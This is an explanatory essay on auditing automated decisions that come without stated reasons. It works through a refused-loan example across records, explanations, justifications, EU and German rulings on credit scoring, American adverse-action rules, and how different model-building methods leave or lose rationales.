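# Auditing machine-made decisions that come without a stated rationale

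## What it means to audit a machine's decision

Auditing an automated decision means checking, independently of the people who run the system, what the system decided, what it based the decision on, and whether the decision met the applicable standard. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case or produces the output that a person mainly relies on to make one. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate, and American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many of these systems learn from data, and their developers choose them for how well they perform. As a result, there is often no record of the reasons for a particular decision, and sometimes the reasons can't be worked out afterwards.

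Suppose a lender refuses a loan whenever its software estimates the risk of default at more than 40%. The software estimates a 60% risk for an applicant with a low income and one missed payment, and the lender refuses her. An auditor needs a record to establish what happened, an explanation to establish why it happened, and a justification to establish whether it was right. The lender may well have one of these and lack the other two.

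### How the lender gets to 60%

A model is a formula, or a program that works like one, for turning facts about a case into an output. These facts are called features. Here they are income and missed payments, though a real lender would use many more. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. In training, a computer compares the model's estimates for past borrowers with what those borrowers later did, and adjusts the weights until the two agree as closely as possible. The threshold is the cut-off, here 40%, that turns an estimate into a decision. The lender's managers chose it separately from the training.

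Suppose the model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It starts from −1.6 and adds 1.0 for a low income and 1.0 for a missed payment, so this applicant's total, z, is 0.4. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1, here 0.60. Without the missed payment, the total would have been −0.6 and the risk about 0.35, and the lender would have granted the loan.

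This is an interpretable model, meaning that a trained person can read and follow its whole calculation. Górski (2026) uses logistic regression as the example in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. A large neural network spreads the calculation over millions of weights or more, and an engineer will usually learn nothing about how income affects the result by looking at one of them. Even in the simple model, the weight of 1.0 for a missed payment was calculated from past borrowers' files, not chosen by anyone at the lender.

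### One refusal, three questions

To establish what happened, the auditor needs the inputs, the model version, the estimate, the threshold in force that day and the name of whoever issued the refusal. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) judges the quality of a record separately from the merits of the decision, because a full record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error. Brandes also constructed a false record that passed every automatic check. If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, the lender's file will still show it, with a date, and the auditor will discover the mistake only by checking a source outside the file.

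The record includes the figure of 60% but not how income and the missed payment produced it. The auditor also needs an explanation, an account of what led the system to its output. With the logistic regression, the weights provide that explanation. With a neural network, the lender would probably use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision by probing the model. Post-hoc explanations may vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what actually drove the decision. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, may also be unfaithful.

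A justification is an account of why the output is right by a legal, factual or moral standard. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a refused loan to show how this differs from an explanation. The lender explains that the applicant's income is too low to cover the instalments safely. The applicant can accept this explanation and still ask who set the required level. The lender then has to defend its credit policy, for instance by arguing that it keeps people out of debts they cannot repay.

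"Right" is ambiguous. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that are wrong about the actual outcome from decisions that are wrong about what the person's features warrant. If the 60% estimate of default risk is accurate, about forty out of a hundred applicants like this one would have repaid. Refusing any of those forty is a mistake of the first kind, even though the estimate was as good as the information allowed. If people with her income and a single missed payment in fact default only 30% of the time, the mistake is of the second kind. An auditor who has ruled out both mistakes still does not know whether 40% is a defensible cut-off, or whether the lender may count missed payments at all.

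A calculation may be easy to follow and still be unjustifiable. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO helped choose which student grants to check with a simple rule based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's home and the parents' home. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how outside auditors, using data and documents from the agency, found that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

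Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a decision can be justified without being explained, and that the justification is what matters. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what really motivated the trial judge. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Górski argues along similar lines about credit: nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, and a refused applicant needs an argument from facts and rules that she can dispute.

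An audit should consider what caused a decision as well as whether the decision can be justified. An appeals judge can review the trial judge's written opinion, but a lender's model produces no such opinion, so any justification comes from somebody else, probably later, and probably from somebody with a stake in the result. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects job applicants by home address and says it wants to support the local economy, when the effect, and perhaps the purpose, is to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse districts. An auditor who weighed only the justification might well pass that company. Even Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so the real cause of a decision sometimes matters, and an auditor cannot know in advance when it will.

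Writers use these terms differently. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found justification used as a synonym for explanation, as a type of explanation and as a separate category. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. The usage here is closer to that of Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *AI RMF 1.0*, the framework for managing AI risks from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes transparency (what happened), explainability (how the system made the decision) and interpretability (why it made the decision and what the output means to the user). An auditor who asks why a decision was made is asking about both explainability and interpretability. None of the three terms covers whether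 the decision was right.

### Auditability and the words near it

Auditing is an activity, and a system is auditable if it and its records let an independent party check a definite claim about its decisions. Verma and colleagues define auditability in much the same way, as the features of a system and the processes around it that make an audit possible. They include reviewability, which means keeping documents and logs about the whole process. *AuditMAI* (2024) instead defines auditability as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. Under that definition, the same lender may be auditable for a regulator who can demand its files but not for a journalist who cannot. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats auditability as something to establish before a system goes into use, and as necessary but not sufficient for responsible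 use.

People can audit a system even if it is barely auditable. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, has a secret formula, but journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. They found that it labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants who did not. The company that sells COMPAS disputed the charge of bias. The journalists had shown a pattern in the results, but they could not show what had gone into any individual score. A system can also be auditable without being audited, as when a lender keeps perfect files that nobody inspects.

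The claim in this definition must be definite. For AI systems that act on a firm's behalf, Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires four things to be specified before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our lending is fair" meets none of these requirements. "Every application refused in March had an estimated risk above 40% under version 3 of the model" meets the first two. To meet the others, the lender would have to name the records and who writes them, and set the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor could then find the claim supported, contradicted or, if a necessary record is missing, undecidable.

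Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with auditability, and the loan case separates them.

- Transparency is the availability of information about a system. The lender might publish its threshold and its full list of features, and an outsider would still have no means of checking that it applied them to this applicant. It might equally keep the model secret from the public and open everything to a regulator, which would make it auditable without being transparent to the public.
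- An explanation may reach the applicant in a letter: the missed payment raised your estimate. If the lender has since replaced the model and deleted her inputs, nobody can test whether the letter is true.
- Traceability, in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), is the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. An investigator might follow the 60% back to a model version, a set of training files and an entry at a credit bureau without learning whether any of them was fit for the purpose. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, makes a related point about software releases: a check for justifiability can return a "no", and tracing cannot.
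- Accountability, in a definition by Bovens that Brandes adopts, is a relationship. Someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. Suppose an auditor proves that the missed payment was another person's, and no one has the power to make the lender reopen the case. The decision was auditable, and the lender is still not accountable for it.

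### Reasons for the refusal and reasons for the system

A stated rationale consists of the reasons that someone wrote down and actually used to make a decision. A loan officer leaves one by noting "income does not cover the instalments" and refusing the loan on that ground. A design rationale consists of the developers' reasons for building the system as they did, such as why they trained it to predict default, used particular borrowers' files and set the threshold at 40%. The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, draws a similar distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs a system through its design and use, and outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people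 also need the design reasons to contest a decision, because a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its lifecycle.

The lender can have an excellent rationale for its system's design but no stated rationale for most of its decision about this applicant. A memo might show that loans above 40% risk lose money on average. That is a reason for the threshold, and it covers the last step of every refusal, including hers. It doesn't cover the step from her circumstances to 60%, which relied on weights learned in training and for which nobody gave reasons. Staff can write reasons afterwards, and they may be accurate, but as Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation.

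### Who asks, and what they need

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a better result next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) sets out these three aims, which call for different answers. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which change in the input would have changed the decision, for example that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. This is useful for her next application, but less useful if she thinks the lender should ignore a single missed payment, because it takes the lender's rule for granted. That complaint requires contestability, the ability to get a wrong decision reviewed and reversed, so she needs the lender's justification and somewhere to take her objection.

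The operator, here the lender, mostly wants to know whether the model works. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of an explanation written for developers. It lists how much each feature contributed and warns of a high error rate among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. Most applicants would not understand it. Górski reports that banks use interpretability mainly for this kind of internal check, and doubts that any single explanation can serve developers, auditors, oversight boards and clients. Operators also run their own audits, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders have little trust in them, partly because operators rarely share the results outside the company.

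A regulator learns little from one refusal. It needs the design rationale, the decisions on many applicants and a way to test the lender's answers. These needs are separate from whatever the law requires the lender to tell each applicant. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat asking people as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting the material or redoing the work. In the loan case, redoing the work means running the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and checking whether the result is 60%.

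A court deciding a single dispute will want to know which grounds the lender relied on at the time. American courts already require government agencies to defend their decisions on the original grounds. In 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not add a new one, and Brandes applies this rule to decision records in general. By that standard, a lender that cited a missed payment in its letter could not defend the refusal in court by citing an unstable job. The judge also needs evidence that the lender does not control, such as the credit bureau's copy of the payment history, to check whether the lender's file is accurate.

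## Establishing which explanations are owed, and to whom

The explanation the refused applicant can demand depends mainly on where she lives and how far the lender relied on its software. In the European Union, three laws may help her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds every "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. The AI Act binds "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and imposes extra duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, and Colorado has passed a broader statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189.

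| Rule | Role of the software | Effect on the person | Who must answer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Legal or similarly significant | The controller, which may be a credit bureau | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | No further test | The lender | 20 November 2026 |
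| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | Probably 2 December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | None needed | Refusal of credit or another adverse action | The lender | 1970s |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The software materially influences a consequential decision | Adverse outcome | The deployer | 1 January 2027 |

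The lender in the example automatically refuses everyone above 40%, which is the easy case under the GDPR. If a loan officer considered the estimate along with other evidence and decided for herself, the refusal would no longer rest "solely" on automated processing, but the Consumer Credit Directive and the American rules would still apply. If she merely passed on the software's answer, the refusal would still be solely automated, because European data-protection authorities count only human involvement that could change the result.

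### When a score is the decision

Many lenders buy their estimates from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records and sells scores based on them. Applicants used to be unable to get an explanation from either one, because the bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau replied that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, closed this gap in December 2023 in a case concerning SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract with the person, in which case the bureau owes the explanation.

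The ruling also put the legality of scoring in doubt. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. A bureau has no contract with most of the people it scores, so it needs either such a law or their explicit consent.

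### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Where a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) also lets them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. Recitals form part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no rights by itself.

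Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. On their reading, a lender could comply by describing in general terms how its scoring worked, even before it made any decision. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" under the GDPR only if it helps a person use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

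The CJEU took the second view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

The judges reasoned that people cannot express their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. They held that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The right comes from the article, which is binding, and the recital supported the judges' conclusion.

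### What the Court accepts as an explanation

A controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU held that a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The lender in the example could not comply by sending the applicant its weights and formula.

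The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation of CK's result. It did not rule that such an explanation is always enough. A counterfactual that covers only one item leaves out the others that affected the result.

It also held that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty. A lender that replaces its logistic regression with a neural network owes the same explanation, even though it will find it harder to produce. Because the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", a post-hoc explanation that is easy to read but wrong about what drove the estimate does not meet this standard.

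CK had good reason to want proof, because the score she received contradicted the refusal. The Austrian court's expert thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the bureau had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have checked the bureau's account against other cases. The CJEU required the bureau to explain the discrepancy between the two results, but did not give her an automatic right to the list. She can check that her personal data are correct, but it is much harder for her to establish whether the explanation is true.

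### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further detail would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court ruled that national law cannot decide in advance whether access is granted. A controller that believes the information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

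This arrangement has an advantage for an audit, because the authority can inspect material that the applicant will never receive. But it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### Germany's SCHUFA ruling of October 2026

The German Federal Court of Justice had to apply these principles to a bureau's ordinary letters. In the leading case, I ZR 227/25, a man had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over twelve months. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from a single bank. SCHUFA's letter did not explain the differences.

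The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to give the weighting of the most influential criteria. On 21 October 2026 the federal judges set aside that order and sent the case back, along with three similar ones. They held that a person has a right to the explanation only if the score significantly affected him, meaning that a company relied on it decisively in dealing with him. The Dresden judges had treated whether this happened as irrelevant. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If so, he has no right to an explanation of the base score under the federal judges' reading of the GDPR.

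The judges then made the score's effect on a bank's decision much easier to prove. A rejected customer cannot see how the bank decided, so he needs to show only that SCHUFA sent it a score and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. According to Pfitzer, six higher regional courts had demanded more proof. SCHUFA's side pointed out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

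Where the right exists, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the rating it gives each type of data, how it weighs the types against one another, and any obvious puzzle, such as very different scores for the same person. A list of data types rated from "++" to "–" is not enough. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges also rejected the general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. The required explanation goes further than the counterfactual the CJEU had suggested, because a person could know which change would have got his application approved and still not know how SCHUFA weighs his data.

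Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. She argues that this turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage. This is a fair criticism of the court's reading of the GDPR, but in Germany a new statute now addresses much of it.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act with effect from 20 November 2026. It authorises scoring under conditions and so supplies the legal exception that Article 22 requires. Anyone who creates such a score must, on request, disclose:

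- the personal data and criteria used,
- the weighting of categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that influence the score most,
- how informative the particular score is,
- the scores created and who received them.

The section applies even if the person has not been refused anything. It also covers how informative a score is, which the federal judges had held was outside the GDPR's right of access. They had criticised that expression as too vague for a court order, along with "most strongly" as a description of the criteria. Both expressions are now in the statute, so German courts will have to decide what they mean.

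Section 37a also bars scores from using age, sex, name, address, social-network data or payments into and out of bank accounts. A German lender could therefore count the applicant's low income if she declared it, but could not use her account transactions in the score. A bureau's score may include an unpaid debt only on certain grounds, such as a court judgment, the debtor's acknowledgement, or two written reminders followed by no dispute, so a single late payment that prompted no reminders would usually have to be left out.

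### What the newer EU laws add

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if the processing is only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an officer take the final step. A lender that bought the score from a credit bureau must still meet these duties, so it will need enough information from the bureau to do so.

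Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the directive largely does so for ordinary consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more to a self-employed plumber who wants a business loan, and so is not acting as a consumer, or to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects based on a software ranking.

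The amended Article 113 of the AI Act postpones the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter to classify systems as high-risk, so a lender probably owes no explanation under it before December 2027.

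A lender with a simple model might also argue that Article 86 does not apply to it, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of logistic regression outside the Act's definition of an AI system. It could not use that argument against the GDPR or the directive, which apply to the processing of personal data regardless of the technique.

### Specific reasons under American law

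American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The law protects businesses as well as individuals, though the procedure for larger businesses differs.

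The statement must give the principal reasons. Regulation B expressly rules out saying only that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, so "Your estimated risk was above 40%" would fail. Under the official commentary, the statement must include every principal reason, and the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

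The commentary permits several methods for choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just qualified and see where she falls furthest short of them. In the loan example, those people have an estimated risk of 35%, and each has either a low income or a missed payment. Suppose 80 out of 100 have the low income and 20 the missed payment. On average, they have 0.8 points for income and 0.2 for missed payments. The applicant has 1.0 for each, so she is worse by 0.2 on income and by 0.8 on missed payments, and the missed payment comes first. If the proportions were reversed, income would come first, although the model and her file would be the same. To check such a letter, an auditor therefore needs the lender's method for selecting reasons as well as the weights.

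In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, concluded in a circular on complex algorithms that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

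The withdrawal removed the regulator's published reading of the law and suggested that the regulator would enforce that reading less actively. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in force, and applicants can still sue under the Act. Lenders therefore still owe specific and accurate reasons. It is less certain that any federal agency will challenge a lender whose reasons come from an unreliable post-hoc method.

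Colorado's SB 26-189 adds a duty to disclose the software's part in the decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the state's earlier AI Act, which never took effect. The new law covers decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and lending. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the organisation has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can then request their data, have factual errors corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". Organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years.

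Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes three limits on these rights. Organisations must provide human review only as far as is commercially reasonable, only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and an organisation first gets 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the act is due to take effect, to adopt rules on what the disclosure must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay that date.

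### What the applicant would be told

If the applicant lives in the EU and asks for an explanation, an adequate answer might read:

> We used the income you declared and a payment record from a credit bureau. Your income is in our low band, and the record shows one missed payment, in March. Each raised your estimated risk by the same amount on our scoring scale, and together they took it above our limit. With a higher income or no missed payment, you would have got the loan. You can give us your view and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

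In Germany she could also ask for the 60% estimate itself, the names of any companies that received it and an account of how informative it is. An American applicant with the same file might receive this:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your income and a missed payment on a credit account. We used a report from the credit bureau named below. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can request a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the bureau.

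A separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the details about the bureau because the missed payment came from a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose that as well. In Colorado, from January, the applicant should also learn what part the software played and how to ask for a human review.

The European letter is more useful for challenging the decision, because it shows that neither fact would have been enough on its own. Under Regulation B, the American lender can leave that out. But the American applicant gets her reasons, or at least notice of her right to them, without having to know the law. If the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, either letter gives her enough to notice the mistake. She could dispute it with the bureau in the United States, or demand a correction under the GDPR in Europe.

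Neither letter would let her check whether the lender had described its model truthfully. In the EU, that task falls to the data-protection authority, which has the power under Article 58 of the GDPR to demand all the information it needs. The rights to an explanation belong to the person concerned, not to researchers or journalists.

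## Choosing a development method: which ones leave a stated rationale

How much the lender can explain depends largely on how it built its software. If an analyst writes the lending rules by hand and notes why each one is there, the lender has a reason on file for every refusal. If a computer derives the rules from past loans, the lender can explain why it set up the system that way, but often can't explain why the system decided as it did about a particular person. In some intermediate methods, a computer finds the rules, but people can read and approve them before the lender applies them. These methods are usually the best choice for a lender that must give reasons.

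### One step of training

The lender's finished model adds 1.0 for a missed payment. Suppose that partway through training this weight was still 0.50, and the computer came to the file of a borrower who had missed a payment and later defaulted. The model estimated his risk at 0.62. Since he did default, the correct answer was 1, and the estimate was 0.38 too low. The computer then adjusts the weight:

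new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − estimate) × feature

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The feature is 1 because the borrower had missed a payment; for anyone who had not, it would be 0 and the weight would stay the same. The learning rate, here 0.1, is a number the developer picks to keep each adjustment small. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.38 × 1 = 0.538, or about 0.54. With that change alone, the model would put his risk of default at about 0.63, slightly closer to the actual outcome of 1. If he had repaid, the same formula would have cut the weight to about 0.44.

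Training changed the weight of a missed payment to 0.54 only because the new number lowers the error on this borrower's file. Nobody at the lender chose it. A log of every training step would record that same reason millions of times. None of the entries would be about the refused applicant, because her file was not in the training data.

The developers do have a design rationale, and it can change the decision. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a lender may build a credit score to minimise defaults or to maximise profit. A lender seeking profit might have offered this applicant a loan at a higher interest rate. But the design rationale is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why her estimate is 60% and her neighbour's is 20%.

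With logistic regression, the lender can at least say what the finished weight means. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and a weight of 1.0 on missed payments multiplies those odds by about 2.7, whatever the borrower's income. A manager can compare that figure with the lender's experience and adopt it as policy. In a neural network, the computer adjusts every weight in much the same way, but no single weight gives the effect of missed payments, so the manager has no comparable statement to approve.

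### What each method leaves behind

| Method | What the developer can state | What nobody can usually state |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Every condition and cut-off, with the reason for each if someone recorded it | Reasons that the authors never wrote down |
| Scorecard or small decision tree fitted to data | The objective, data, features and threshold, and the finished points or branches | Why a number has its exact value, except that it fits past cases |
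| Large ensemble or neural network | The objective, data, features and threshold | How the features combined to give one person's estimate, in terms a person can follow |
| Evolutionary search | The test that candidates had to pass and the parts they could use | Why the winner has its particular parts, except that it scored best |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward, the permitted actions and the training environment | Why the system prefers one action in a particular situation |
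| Language model | The instructions and documents it received, and some of its training | Which instructions or learned patterns produced the answer |

A scorecard gives points for each feature and adds them up, and a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. An ensemble combines many small models. In gradient boosting, the kind lenders most often consider, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An auditor could read any one of a thousand such trees and still not be able to follow their sum. Neural networks are also complicated by the fact that retraining from a different random starting point can produce an equally accurate model that refuses different people.

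In evolutionary search, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores them, keeps the best, and randomly changes those to produce the next generation. NASA engineers used it to design a small antenna for a 2006 space mission. They could state the signal pattern they needed, but nobody had chosen the angles of the bent wire that resulted. A lender could use the same method to find a short formula for rating loan applicants. Its staff could read the formula, but their only reason for any part of it would be that the formula scored well in the search.

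Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. A lender, for example, might let software adjust credit limits and reward it for profit. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a chess program that learns by playing, guided only by the result of each game. A win makes the program more likely to repeat all the moves that led to it, including the poor ones. The paper also quotes the published description of how AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, chooses a move. AlphaGo simulates many continuations and plays the move it visited most often. This description tells a Go player how the program selects moves, but not why a particular move is good.

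A language model is further removed from the lending decision, because its developers first trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text. The lender may instruct it to refuse anyone whose income does not cover the instalments. That instruction is a stated reason, but the lender cannot tell from the instruction alone whether the model followed it. The model can also write a fluent explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

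Researchers can now trace parts of the calculation inside some neural networks, which helps to establish what caused an output. This does not supply a stated rationale, because no one had adopted that cause as a reason before the output was produced.

### Too complex to follow, or clear but strange

Selbst and Barocas argue that people often confuse two complaints about learned models. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so many and so entangled that nobody can work through them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can see what it relies on but don't understand why that should matter.

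Their minimum test for following a model is whether a person can work out in their head what it would do with a given case. Four properties make this easier, and the lender's logistic regression does well on all of them:

- It is linear on its internal scale: each feature adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the others are.
- It is monotonic: a missed payment always raises the estimate.
- It is continuous: a small change in the total never makes the estimated risk jump. (The 40% threshold does create a jump, between acceptance and refusal.)
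- It has few dimensions, meaning that it uses only two features.

Secrecy is a separate problem from inscrutability, because publishing a model helps only if people can understand it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and that its documentation suggests people could follow its formula if the company published it.

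A method's reputation for transparency also doesn't guarantee that people can follow its results. Generalised additive models, which developers often call "glass boxes", give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Some versions also include a surface for each important pair of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that these surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know of the field. Koike restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

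Reading a model can reveal serious mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The models had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because people with asthma noticed breathing trouble early, went to hospital sooner and received more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the pattern would have sent home patients who survived because of that care. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original 1990s project. The team decided against using them on patients because a readable model trained on the same records had revealed the asthma pattern, and nobody knew what other patterns the networks contained.

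This case makes readable models look more useful than they often are, because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have done if the model had instead linked skin cancer to the risk from pneumonia. They could neither have dismissed the link as a data error nor explained it. Such cases matter because much of machine learning's value lies in finding patterns that people would miss.

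In a study of workers at many companies, the recruitment-software firm Cornerstone OnDemand found that those who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. Suppose the lender finds that applicants who installed their own browser are also more likely to repay. It could keep the feature unless someone shows that it is wrong, which is how Caruana's team and many other technical researchers approach strange patterns. Or it could drop the feature unless someone can explain it, as some legal scholars propose, particularly if the feature puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Both policies depend on somebody's intuition, which may be mistaken. If the lender keeps the feature, it can cite it in a refusal letter, but it can't explain to an applicant why her browser should matter.

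### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins argues that requiring explanations from learned systems defeats the purpose of using them. An explanation should let a person accept or overrule a decision, so that person must be able to tell good grounds from bad ones. A loan officer reviewing the software's decisions, for example, will see that it is unacceptable to refuse someone for being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, but fine to accept someone for having low debts and a high income relative to rent. However, a lender that already knows which considerations are acceptable can program them directly and does not need machine learning, while one that does not know them cannot judge the explanation.

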